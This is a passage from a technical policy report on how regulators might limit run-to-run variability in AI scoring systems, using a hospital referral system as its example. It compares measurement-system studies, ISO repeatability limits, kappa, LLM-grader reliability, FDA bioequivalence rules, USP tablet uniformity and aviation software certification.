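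Three prompt wordings are a poor sample of all the wordings that doctors might use, so a tester can infer little about the rest from a study of three. When a study includes every operator, such as both data centres where a supplier runs the system, the tester can compare their average scores directly. Michael Petrovich, replying to Wheeler, argued that this comparison is often more useful in industry than a variance among operators.

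The tester also needs repeat runs under each condition. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score the same set of calls and split the variance in scores into differences between calls, differences between providers and a remainder. The researchers acknowledge that the remainder mixes random noise with consistent differences in how a model interprets particular texts. For sentiment, the measure on which the models agreed best, differences between calls accounted for 74% of the variance. The other 26% corresponds to 51% of the standard deviation, so it would fail the AIAG's test by a wide margin. Without repeat runs, nobody can tell whether a hospital should average several runs or choose another model.

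Down and colleagues also require operators to take readings in random order, without knowing which numbered part they are measuring. For the referral system, random order prevents a busy afternoon from affecting only one kind of letter. The tester must also turn off any cache, since software that returns its stored first answer will appear perfectly repeatable.

Not all researchers use "reproducibility" in the industrial sense. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found that GPT-5's reproducibility across reworded prompts was higher than its repeatability on 13 of 15 questions about bird flu. That result would make no sense in a gauge study, because changing the operator adds a source of variation. The scoring probably explains it. Shyr and colleagues, who developed a similar measure, compare single runs to assess repeatability but averages of 100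 runs per prompt to assess reproducibility, and averaging removes most of the run-to-run variation. Regulators who limit "reproducibility" would therefore need to specify whether the limit applies to single outputs or to averages.

### A limit based on the decision

For a measurement that decides whether to accept or reject a part, Down and colleagues compare the gauge's variation with the tolerance, the range within which the part is acceptable. The result therefore doesn't depend on how much the other parts vary. For automated equipment that an operator cannot influence, Quality Magazine recommends measuring only repeatability, as a percentage of the tolerance, with at least ten parts and three trials. The tester calculates the variance for each part, averages the variances and takes the square root. This method suits the referral system fairly well, because a clerk who submits a letter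 cannot affect the score.

The international standard ISO 5725 offers a limit that is easier to explain to a hospital. Its first part, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), defines the repeatability limit as the difference that two results should not exceed, with 95% probability, under the same conditions. If one result has a variance of $\sigma^2$, the difference between two independent results has a variance of $2\sigma^2$. On a bell curve, 95% of values are within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so

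$$r=1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times\sigma\approx 2.8\,\sigma$$

For the range of three results the multiplier is 3.3, as Bozonnet (2022), in *Estimating the repeatability limit*, notes.

If the hospital's doctors decide that a difference of up to 10 points between two runs rarely changes an appointment, the standard deviation must be at most 10 divided by 2.77, or 3.6. The system with a standard deviation of 3 has a repeatability limit of 8.3 points, so it passes whichever letters come with it. In a comment on *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study* (Wheeler, 2021), William Levinson similarly considers the gauge's standard deviation more useful than any ratio, because engineers can use it to calculate how often they will pass a bad product or scrap a good one.

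A single limit can still hide differences between letters. Letter A has a standard deviation of 2 and a repeatability limit of 5.5 points, while letter B has a standard deviation of 6 and a limit of 16.6. A limit based on their average variance is 12.4. ISO notes that accuracy can differ at each level of the quantity measured, and the second part of its standard, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), includes a procedure for relating the standard deviation to the level. A regulator could likewise set separate limits for low, middle and high urgency scores.

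The repeatability limit is defined to cover 95% of differences between two runs, so it does not control rare failures. For the system that scores either 70 or 10, the formula gives a limit of about 17 points. Two runs of that system differ by 60 points about 2% of the time, which the definition permits.

Fixed cut-offs cause another difficulty, because a score near the cut-off can fall on either side of it from run to run. Suppose every letter that scores 60 or more goes to an urgent clinic. With a standard deviation of 3, a letter that averages 61 falls below 60 on about 37% of runs, while one that averages 75 almost never does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model called Jev, which estimated the probability that a student's chemistry answer met a marking criterion and passed the answer if that probability was above 0.5. Over five runs, about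 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, all of them in cases where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. The hospital could send letters that score between, say, 54 and 66 to a doctor, so that chance alone would rarely decide who gets an urgent appointment.

### Agreement between labels

ISO 5725 applies only to results on a continuous scale, so it does not cover systems that return a category, such as "urgent" or "routine". *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* got round this limit by coding the four triage colours as 1 to 4, which treats the step from red (immediate) to yellow (delayed) as equal to the step from green (able to walk) to black (expected to die). In 2023, the study ran 391 patient descriptions through GPT-4 ten times with each of nine prompts. The model gave the same colour on all ten runs for only 49% of the combinations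 of patient and prompt.

Its percentages also show why it matters whether variation is expressed as variance or standard deviation. Repetition and prompt wording together made up about 18% of the variation. The components add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of the variance. The corresponding share of the standard deviation is about 43%, which is well over the AIAG's limit, although 18% read directly against the AIAG's marks would fall in the middle band. The researchers did conclude that the model was inadequate for triage.

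For labels, the simplest measure is the share of cases on which two runs agree. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* compared three runs on 408 clinical labels and found that each pair of runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of the labels. Between 14 and 20 labels therefore differed between any two runs, although overall performance was similar in all three.

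High agreement can be misleading when one label is rare. Suppose the referral system labels 100 letters twice, and each run marks 10 as urgent. Both runs mark the same 5 letters urgent and the same 85 routine, so they agree on 90%. Yet half the letters that the first run called urgent became routine in the second. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

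Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90. The expected agreement $p_e$ is what two runs would reach if each assigned its 10 urgent labels at random, 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the disaster study, two specialist doctors agreed on 88.2% of the patients, with a kappa of 0.81.

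Like the gauge percentages, kappa depends on the mix of cases. If half the letters were urgent, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. If a regulator set a minimum kappa, hospitals with few urgent patients would find it harder to meet. For the referral system, it would be more informative to report how often a letter marked urgent on one run is marked routine on the next.

### Separating the grader from the system

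If a human or AI grader scores the system's written summaries, part of the spread in the scores comes from the grader. Suppose the system summarises one letter 50 times, an AI grader marks each summary once out of 100, and the marks have a standard deviation of 5. That figure includes the grader's variation as well as the system's, so a regulator who attributed all of it to the system would overstate how much the system varies.

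To test this, the tester can run a second study in which the grader marks the same summary 50 times, then does the same for several others. If the marks for each summary have a standard deviation of 4, the grader accounts for 16 of the original variance of 25. Assuming that the grader's noise is independent of the system's, the remaining variance is 9, a standard deviation of 3. The supplier would therefore have been blamed for variation that came mostly from the grader.

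The size of this effect varies widely between graders. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three language models each judged the same answers from a chatbot benchmark three times. Their consistency across runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that handles more than two sets of ratings), ranged from 0.265 to 0.563, well below the desired 0.8. Even the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reported that the model Luna's repeated judgements matched in 71 of 82 cases, or 86.6%. The two studies used different tasks, so the higher figure does not show that graders have become more consistent.

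Human evaluators are not necessarily more reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), they rated a model's interpretations of what people had said. A single evaluator's reliability was between 0.49 and 0.55, on a scale like that of the intraclass correlation. The researchers averaged three evaluators' ratings for each item to reach an acceptable level of reliability.

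Averaging also makes AI grading more repeatable. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.748 for one grading and 0.937 for the average of five. In the AIAG's terms, the grader's share of the standard deviation fell from 50% to 25%. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which repeated each judgement 50 times, found little benefit beyond about 20 repeats.

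Researchers also disagree about how much grader noise is acceptable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) follows a convention from psychological testing and accepts a judge if more than 70% of the variance reflects real differences in quality. That allows up to 30% of the variance to be error, over three times the AIAG's maximum of 9%. Neither figure comes from an analysis of how an error could harm a patient. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector AI, instead compared the noise with the differences between the models it ranked. The researchers had an AI judge mark 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty was small enough for the scores to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the gap between neighbours in the ranking, so the researchers advised readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers.

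More repeats cannot remove the effect of a grader's consistent preferences. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), in which four AI evaluators rated 18 counselling sessions three times each, distinguishes agreement among one system's runs from agreement among independent raters. In the summary example, the remaining variance of 9 may include this effect. If the grader gives short summaries higher marks and the system's summaries vary in length, the marks will vary even when a doctor would find every summary equally useful.

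The tester therefore needs several graders to mark the same summaries. Educational researchers analyze such marks with generalizability theory, which extends the gauge study to any number of sources of variation. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to essays by 30 writers, scored by two human and seven AI raters. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses the theory to decide whether an audit of AI brand recommendations needs more repeats, more models or both.

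Suppose that one grader's biases account for 5 of the remaining variance of 9, and real differences in quality for only 4. If that grader marked every summary sixteen times and the tester averaged the marks, the variance from noise would fall from 16 to 1, but the 5 from bias would remain, so grading would still add a variance of 6. If sixteen different graders each marked every summary once, averaging would reduce both sources, and grading would add only about 1.3, as long as the graders' biases were independent. Models trained on similar data may well share a bias toward short summaries, so the tester should include some doctors among the graders.

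## Drug rules for equivalence and tablet uniformity

Drug regulators often compare two products, whereas a gauge study examines one instrument. For example, a company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the generic behaves like an approved brand-name drug. The same tablet can produce different blood levels in the same person on different days, much as the referral system gives one letter different scores, so the comparison has to account for variation in both products. The hospital needs a similar comparison when its supplier wants to replace version 3.1 of the system with version 3.2.

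The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current statistical guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), in May. In the notice announcing it, FDA (2026) describes clarifications about sample sizes and outliers since the 2022 draft and mentions no change to the numerical limits. The guidance is not binding, so a company may propose another method that satisfies the law.

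### The crossover study

In the usual study, healthy adults take one dose of the generic (the test product) and one of the brand-name drug (the reference product), in random order. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), a companion guidance on applications to sell generics, recommends taking 12 to 18 blood samples after each dose and leaving enough time between doses for the first to leave the body. Researchers use the samples to calculate the drug's peak concentration and the area under its concentration curve, which measures total exposure.

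Statisticians call this a crossover design. One volunteer may absorb twice as much of a drug as another, but that affects both products and cancels out when researchers compare the two doses in the same person. The remaining variation is mostly within-subject variability, which is how much the same person's absorption differs from one occasion to the next. It corresponds to run-to-run variability if the volunteer is treated as the letter and each dose as a run.

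The researchers then take the logarithm of each exposure, because differences between drug products tend to be proportional. A product that delivers 10% less lowers a high exposure by more units than a low one, but lowers both logarithms by the same amount. Converting the average of the logarithms back to ordinary units gives the geometric mean. The researchers estimate the ratio of the test product's geometric mean to the reference product's.

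To pass, the company must show that the true ratio lies between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetric on the logarithmic scale, at −0.223 and +0.223, because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8.

The company does this with two one-sided tests. One must reject the possibility that the true ratio is 80% or less, and the other that it is 125% or more. Each has a 5% risk of error, so a product whose true ratio is exactly 80% has at most a 5% chance of passing. As FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) explains, an analyst can do both tests at once by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the ratio and checking that it lies entirely within the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves 5% beyond each end, matching the 5% risk in each test.

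An ordinary significance test would put the burden of proof in the wrong place. It checks whether the data show a difference, so a company could pass by testing too few people to find one.

By 1992, FDA had recommended this procedure, usually with limits of 80% and 125%. The agency attributes the limits to "a clinical judgment" that products outside them should not reach the market. They were not calculated from how much a given change in blood level harms patients, but FDA applies them exactly. After rounding to two decimal places, the interval must start at 80.00% or higher and end at 125.00% or lower.

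### How more volunteers can rescue a noisy product

Suppose 24 volunteers take both products and the observed ratio is 0.95. The 90% confidence interval for the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\ln(0.95)\pm t\, s_W\sqrt{2/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of volunteers, $t$ is a multiplier from statistical tables (1.72 for 24 volunteers), and $s_W$ is the within-subject standard deviation of the logarithms. Researchers usually report variability as a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. A coefficient of 20% corresponds to an $s_W$ of 0.198.

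The half-width of the interval is then 1.72 × 0.198 × √(2/24), or 0.098. The logarithm of 0.95 is −0.051, so the interval runs from −0.149 to 0.047. Converted back from logarithms, the interval is about 86% to 105%, so the product passes.

With a coefficient of variation of 40%, $s_W$ is 0.385 and the interval runs from about 78% to 115%. This product fails, although its observed ratio is also 0.95. An ordinary significance test would have found no difference between it and the brand-name drug, because the interval includes 100%.

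The company can repeat the study with 48 volunteers. If the ratio is again 0.95, the interval narrows to about 83% to 108% and the product passes. The extra volunteers make the estimate of the average more certain, but blood levels vary as much as before, and patients are still exposed to that variation.

The standard test therefore limits variability only by making variable products more expensive to test. *Implementation of a Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence Approach for Highly Variable Generic Drug* (Davit, Chen and colleagues, 2012) gives the number of volunteers a company needs for an 80% chance of passing if both products vary equally.

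| Within-subject coefficient of variation | True ratio 100% | True ratio 105% | True ratio 110% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| 30% | 32 | 38 | 68 |
| 45% | 66 | 80 | 142 |
| 60% | 108 | 132 | 236 |
| 75% | 156 | 190 | 340 |

### Limits that widen with the reference product

FDA classes a drug as highly variable if its within-subject coefficient of variation is 30% or more. In a survey of generics that the agency reviewed from 2003 to 2005, about a fifth met this description. For such drugs, even the brand-name product may fail an equivalence test against itself. Davit and colleagues cite studies of two such drugs, chlorpromazine and verapamil, in support. They also worry about exposing large numbers of volunteers to a drug for no benefit, and warn that the expense could deter companies from developing generics.

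FDA's solution was to let the limits widen with the variability of the reference product. The criterion is

$$\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_R)^2}{\sigma_{WR}^2}<\left(\frac{\ln 1.25}{0.25}\right)^2$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_R$ are the average logarithms for the test and reference products, and $\sigma_{WR}$ is the reference product's within-subject standard deviation. Taking square roots shows that the averages may differ by up to 0.89 of the reference product's standard deviations. If its coefficient of variation is 40%, the limits for the ratio become about 71% and 141%.

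FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2021), a draft whose statistical instructions have since moved into the main guidance, sets out the steps:

1. Give each volunteer the reference product at least twice, and estimate its within-subject standard deviation.
2. If the estimate is below 0.294, which corresponds to a coefficient of variation of 30%, use the ordinary limits of 80% and 125%.
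3. If it is 0.294 or more, multiply the right-hand side of the criterion by $\sigma_{WR}^2$, subtract the result from $(\mu_T-\mu_R)^2$, and calculate a 95% upper confidence bound for the difference. The bound must be zero or less.
4. Check that the observed ratio itself is between 80% and 125%.

The noisy product that failed with 24 volunteers would pass this test if the brand-name drug were equally noisy. If each of 24 volunteers took the noisy product once and the brand-name drug twice, the upper bound would be about −0.06.

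The justification for wider limits depends on the history of the reference product. In *Statistical Methods for Narrow Therapeutic Index and Highly Variable Drug Products*, Schuirmann (2023), an FDA statistician, argues that a brand-name drug has gone through clinical trials and that FDA assumes it is safe and effective. If its blood levels vary widely within one person, patients must be able to tolerate wide variation. This argument applies only to the reference product's variability, so Schuirmann rejects scaling the limits by the overall noise in the study, since that would give a badly made generic wider limits.

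But the method doesn't cap the generic's own variability. A more variable generic is less likely to pass because its average is less certain, but here too the company can compensate by recruiting more volunteers.

An FDA working group chose the constants after simulating a million studies for each set of conditions. Davit and colleagues report that a constant of 0.25 in the criterion made good products more likely to pass than the ordinary test did, without passing a relatively large number of studies when the ratio was 1.2 or more. It also raised the rate of false acceptance less than a constant of 0.294 would have.

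Starting to scale at 0.294 further reduces false acceptance, measured against limits that widen from 0.25 onwards, but it also makes the limits jump at that point. A reference product with a measured standard deviation of 0.293 gets limits of 80% and 125%, while one at 0.294 gets about 77% and 130%. A small error in estimating the reference product's variability can therefore determine whether a generic passes.

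The fourth step, a limit on the observed ratio, was controversial. In 2006, most members of FDA's advisory committee voted against it or abstained, but the agency adopted it anyway. Supporters thought the limit would give doctors and patients more confidence in the result. In simulations of drugs with a coefficient of variation above 50% to 60%, this limit mattered more than the scaled one, so the most variable drugs gain less from scaling.

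### Stricter limits where small differences cause harm

For some drugs, a small change in dose or blood level can make treatment fail or cause life-threatening side effects. FDA calls these narrow therapeutic index drugs. One is warfarin, which prevents blood clots but causes bleeding if the level is too high. FDA's *Draft Guidance on Warfarin Sodium* (2026) notes that doctors adjust the dose in steps of 10% to 25%, so an error of 20% could be as large as a deliberate dose change.

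These drugs usually vary little within one person, and FDA uses the same scaling idea to tighten the limits. The criterion has the same form, but with 1/0.9 (about 1.11) in place of 1.25 and 0.10 in place of 0.25. The generic must also pass the ordinary test, so the limits never become wider than 80% to 125%. The two versions of scaling give these limits for the ratio:

| Reference product's coefficient of variation | Highly variable drug rule | Narrow therapeutic index rule |
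|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80–125% | 95–105% |
| 10% | 80–125% | 90–111% |
| 20% | 80–125% | 81–123% |
| 40% | 71–141% | 80–125% |

FDA also directly limits the generic's variability for these drugs. Each volunteer takes both the generic and the reference product twice, so that researchers can estimate the within-subject standard deviation of each. The upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's standard deviation to the reference product's must not exceed 2.5.

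A limit of 2.5 allows the generic more than six times the reference product's variance, but in a small study the measured ratio must be well below 2.5 to pass. With 24 volunteers, the upper end of the interval is about 1.43 times the measured ratio, so the generic passes only if its measured standard deviation is no more than about 1.75 times the reference product's. With more volunteers, a company could pass with a measured ratio closer to 2.5, but a product whose true ratio is 3 would be unlikely to pass however many volunteers it recruited.

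### Adding the variances to the comparison

FDA uses another criterion, population bioequivalence, mainly for laboratory tests of products such as inhaled drugs. It combines the difference in averages and the difference in variances in a single number:

$$\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_R)^2+\sigma_T^2-\sigma_R^2}{\max(\sigma_R^2,\ \sigma_0^2)}\le\theta_P$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ are the total variances of the two products, again on the logarithmic scale. The constant $\sigma_0$ is 0.1, in both the 2022 draft and the instructions that FDA (2025) revised for an inhaled budesonide suspension. It stops the limit from becoming impossibly tight when the reference product barely varies. In the draft, the limit $\theta_P$ is 2.089, which comes from an allowed ratio of 1.11 between the averages and an allowance of 0.01 for the variances:

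$$\theta_P=\frac{(\ln 1.11)^2+0.01}{0.01}=2.089$$

The criterion compares the difference between one unit of the generic and one unit of the brand-name drug with the difference between two units of the brand-name drug. When the brand-name drug's standard deviation is above 0.1, a limit of 2.089 allows the typical size of the first difference to be up to 1.43 times that of the second.

Because the criterion adds the two parts together, a less variable generic can differ more from the reference average. If the reference product has a standard deviation of 0.2, a generic with the same standard deviation could, by this criterion alone, average up to 33% higher. The limit would fall to 20% if the generic's standard deviation were 0.3 and rise to 40% if it were 0.1. The company still has to use a 95% upper confidence bound to show that its product meets the criterion.

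That trade-off may be sensible for an inhaler, but it would be a poor one for the referral system. Suppose a regulator adapts the formula to urgency scores and requires that the squared difference in averages, plus the new version's run-to-run variance minus the old version's, be at most 25. If versions 3.1 and 3.2 both have a standard deviation of 6, the average may shift by 5 points. If version 3.2 has a standard deviation of only 2, the average may shift by about 7.5. Patients whose scores are consistently 7 points too low would gain nothing from the improved repeatability. Separate limits on the shift and on the variability would prevent a reduction in variability from allowing a larger shift.

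### Tablet uniformity

Tablets from one batch also differ from each other, and the rule for this needs no reference product. It appears in *Uniformity of Dosage Units*, chapter 905 of the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a collection of quality standards for medicines. An analyst measures the drug content of ten tablets as a percentage of the amount on the label, and calculates an acceptance value:

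$$AV=|M-\bar{X}|+ks$$

$\bar{X}$ is the average content, $s$ is the standard deviation, $k$ is 2.4 for ten tablets, and $M$ is the acceptable average closest to $\bar{X}$. For an ordinary product, whose target is the amount on the label, averages from 98.5% to 101.5% are acceptable and make the first term zero. $M$ is 98.5% for lower averages and 101.5% for higher ones.

The batch passes if the acceptance value is 15.0 or less. Otherwise, the analyst tests 20 more tablets and recalculates the value from all 30, using a $k$ of 2.0 because a larger sample gives a more certain estimate of the standard deviation. The acceptance value must again be 15.0 or less, and no single tablet may differ from $M$ by more than 25% of $M$.

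Suppose ten tablets average 97%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The acceptance value is 1.5 + 2.4 × 4 = 11.1, so the batch passes. If the standard deviation is 7 instead, the acceptance value is 1.5 + 2.4 × 7 = 18.3, and the analyst has to test 20 more tablets. If all 30 tablets together have that same average and standard deviation, the acceptance value is 1.5 + 2 × 7 = 15.5, and the batch fails.

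That second batch would still fail if an analyst tested thousands of its tablets, because testing more tablets does not reduce the standard deviation among them. In the generic-drug test, by contrast, the interval narrows as the number of volunteers grows. The USP formula limits the variation among the tablets that patients receive.

USP applies the result of its uniformity test only to the tablets tested, so a pass does not show with any stated confidence that the rest of the batch would pass.

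### Comparing an update with the approved system

The generic-drug test is fairly easy to apply to an update of the referral system. Both versions can score the same letters, just as each volunteer takes both drugs, and the runs need no gap between them if the system stores nothing from earlier letters. The tester should compare differences in points instead of ratios, because a change from 2 to 4 doubles the score without affecting anyone's appointment, while a change from 58 to 62 could move a patient across a cut-off.

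Suppose the hospital's doctors decide that the average score may shift by at most 2 points. The tester draws 200 letters at random from last year's referrals, runs each one ten times on each version, and averages the runs. Across the letters, version 3.2 scores 1 point lower on average, and the differences between the versions have a standard deviation of 8. The 90% confidence interval for the average shift is about −1.9 to −0.1, which lies between −2 and 2, so the update passes. The difference would be statistically significant in an ordinary test at the same confidence level, because the interval excludes zero, but it is too small to matter by the doctors' standard.

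That standard deviation of 8 deserves more attention than the average. If each version has a run-to-run standard deviation of 3, repetition accounts for less than 2 of the 64 units of variance, and the rest comes from letters that the new version treats differently. If those shifts follow a bell curve, about one letter in five has moved by more than 10 points, some up and some down. The test of the average does not detect these shifts because they largely cancel out.

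Drug statisticians call this effect subject-by-formulation interaction. It occurs when a new version of a drug raises blood levels in some people and lowers them in others. FDA once planned to include it in a criterion called individual bioequivalence. From 1999 to 2001, companies analyzed modified-release drugs this way, because these drugs control how quickly a dose enters the body and seemed most likely to show the effect. According to Davit and colleagues, the data contained no clinically significant interactions, and FDA dropped the plan.

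An AI regulator shouldn't assume the same result. Retraining can easily make a model better at handling joint pain and worse at handling back pain, so the case for including the interaction is stronger for AI than it was for tablets. The simplest rule would limit the share of letters whose average score changes by more than a stated amount.

Averaging also lets a supplier hide run-to-run variability. Suppose version 3.2 has a run-to-run standard deviation of 20 but the same average shift of −1. With ten runs per letter, the interval would be about −2.2 to 0.2 and the update would fail, but with 100 runs it would narrow to about −1.95 to −0.05 and the update would pass. Extra runs cost far less than extra volunteers, so suppliers would face almost none of the indirect pressure to reduce variability that the expense of larger trials puts on drug makers.

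The regulator therefore needs a separate limit on variability. The rule for narrow therapeutic index drugs is a good model, but its ratio of 2.5 is too high. If version 3.1 has a standard deviation of 3, that ratio would let version 3.2 have a standard deviation of almost 7.5. The repeatability limit for two runs would then rise from about 8 points to 21.

The test can support a much tighter limit. With 200 letters and ten runs of each, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 4% above the measured ratio, assuming the scores follow a bell curve and vary equally for every letter. A regulator could set the limit at 1.2, and a supplier whose update matched the old version would still pass comfortably. If version 3.1 were deterministic, its standard deviation would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. To avoid this, the regulator could adopt a minimum value like $\sigma_0$ in population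 bioequivalence, treating any reference standard deviation below, say, 1 point as 1 point.

If each version of an AI system may differ from the last by up to 2 points, ten updates could lower the average by almost 20 points without any version failing the test. FDA prevents this drift among generic drugs by choosing the reference product for each study, ordinarily the brand-name drug rather than an older generic.

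For the referral system, the tester would have to compare every update with version 3.1, or another version the regulator chose. Someone would therefore have to keep version 3.1 running. US regulations already require drug companies to keep samples of both products from a study for five years. Stored scores would be enough for letters in the original test, but if the hospital's patients change, the tester will need to run new letters on the old system.

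### Systems with no suitable reference

The first referral system on the market has no approved predecessor, but a regulator could reasonably compare its average score with that of the doctors who currently sort the letters. Scaling the limits to the doctors' variability is harder to defend, because hospitals with less consistent doctors would have to accept less accurate systems. Suppose that doctors' scores for the same letter have a standard deviation of 15 points. The rule for highly variable drugs allows the averages to differ by 0.89 standard deviations, so the system's average could be about 13 points too low. If the doctors' standard deviation were 3 points, the allowed difference would be under 3 points.

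Scaling to an approved AI system has the same effect, and the two reasons for allowing it in drugs are weaker for AI. The first is that clinical trials of the brand-name drug showed that patients tolerate its variability. The supplier of the referral system might have a comparable argument if a trial had followed patients' outcomes while the system's scores varied, but a high score on a set of test letters is no substitute for such a trial. The second is that scaling spares volunteers needless testing, but running an AI system on a letter another thousand times harms no one. A regulator may still want to tighten the limits when a reference system is very consistent, as FDA does for warfarin.

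The tablet rule needs no reference system, but it does need a target, which for a tablet is the dose on the label. A referral letter has no target score unless a panel of doctors assigns one, and panels disagree. Suppose the panel gives letter B a 72, and the system averages 70 with a standard deviation of 6. With the USP multiplier for ten results (2.4) and no tolerance around the target, the acceptance value is 2 + (2.4 × 6) = 16.4, which would fail a limit of 15.

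This method also has two weaknesses. First, it allows a large error if the system is perfectly repeatable, so a system that is always exactly 14 points too low would have an acceptance value of 14 and pass. Second, it can miss rare failures. The 70-or-10 system, which returns the low score once in 100 runs, has about a 90% chance of returning ten 70s in a row. If the panel's target is also 70, the acceptance value is then zero. The rule about individual tablets would catch a score of 10, but it applies only after the first ten results fail.

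Whichever method a regulator uses, it cannot use the drug margin. Even among drugs, where blood levels have a common meaning, one range did not suit every product. FDA's advisory committee complained in 2004 of "undue reliance" on 80% to 125%, and the agency now uses different limits for highly variable drugs and for drugs like warfarin. FDA's reasons for treating warfarin strictly include the narrow gap between effective and toxic levels, the severity of the harm and the small steps in which doctors adjust the dose. Similarly, a hospital that knows how many points delay an appointment must also consider how the delay affects the patient and whether a doctor reads the letter before anyone acts on the score. A two-point margin might be generous for suspected cancer near the cut-off for an urgent clinic, but unnecessarily strict for long-standing knee pain.

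## Software certification in aviation and gambling

Aviation regulators set stricter limits on failures that would do more harm. The strictest limit is about one failure per billion flight hours, but regulators do not require software makers to show by testing that a program meets it. Gambling regulators certify software whose output must be random, and they do check its results against a numerical standard.

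### From a failure condition to a software level

A catastrophic failure condition in a large passenger aircraft is one that would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. US and European guidance limits the probability of each such condition to at most about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators based this figure on accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them caused by failures of aircraft systems. They decided that system failures in new aircraft should cause no more than that, or one serious accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided this limit equally among them.

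Safety engineers work out the worst failure condition each piece of software could contribute to. That condition determines the software's level under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. For example, if wrong airspeed readings on both pilots' displays could cause a crash, the display software would ordinarily be Level A.

| Worst failure condition | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C | Failure-free testing needed to show the target |
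|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 340,000 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 3,400 years |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 34 years |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 (for reference) | D | 26 | 4 months |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 | none |

The objectives concern how engineers develop and check the software. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If an alarm should sound when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, the engineers must test it with both conditions true and with each one true alone.

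DO-178C sets no failure rate for software and warns that a software level does not imply one. Safety engineers therefore cannot use Level A in a calculation as they would use the failure rate of a pump. The standard's drafters did not trust the available methods for predicting software reliability. Level A approval means the developers followed a process that engineers believe produces very reliable software.

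That process checks the software against its requirements, which may be wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its designers had specified, but it acted on false data from a single sensor.

### Why nobody tests for one in a billion

The last column of the table follows from an argument that the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made in the early 1990s in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They start from the fact that software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the beginning, and its failures look random only because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. A deterministic program can therefore still have a failure rate.

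Suppose the probability of failure in one trial is $p$, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true probability is no higher than $p$, a tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Testing software against a target of one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program and must start the test again.

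In a slightly different calculation, Butler and Finelli work out how long a tester should expect to wait for one failure from a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The answer is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it is still 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by a different argument. If software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nobody had any earlier reason to trust or distrust it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. In a separate paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

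Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how a program improves as programmers fix it. One program's failure probability had fallen from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after they had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

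The argument has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely, which matters for AI. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so a tiny failure probability per input adds up quickly over an hour. A system that receives one input a day can have a much higher failure probability per input and still meet the same hourly target. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected 1.3 years of testing before the first failure for a system that receives one input a day, and 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They add that testers must check whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than running the program.

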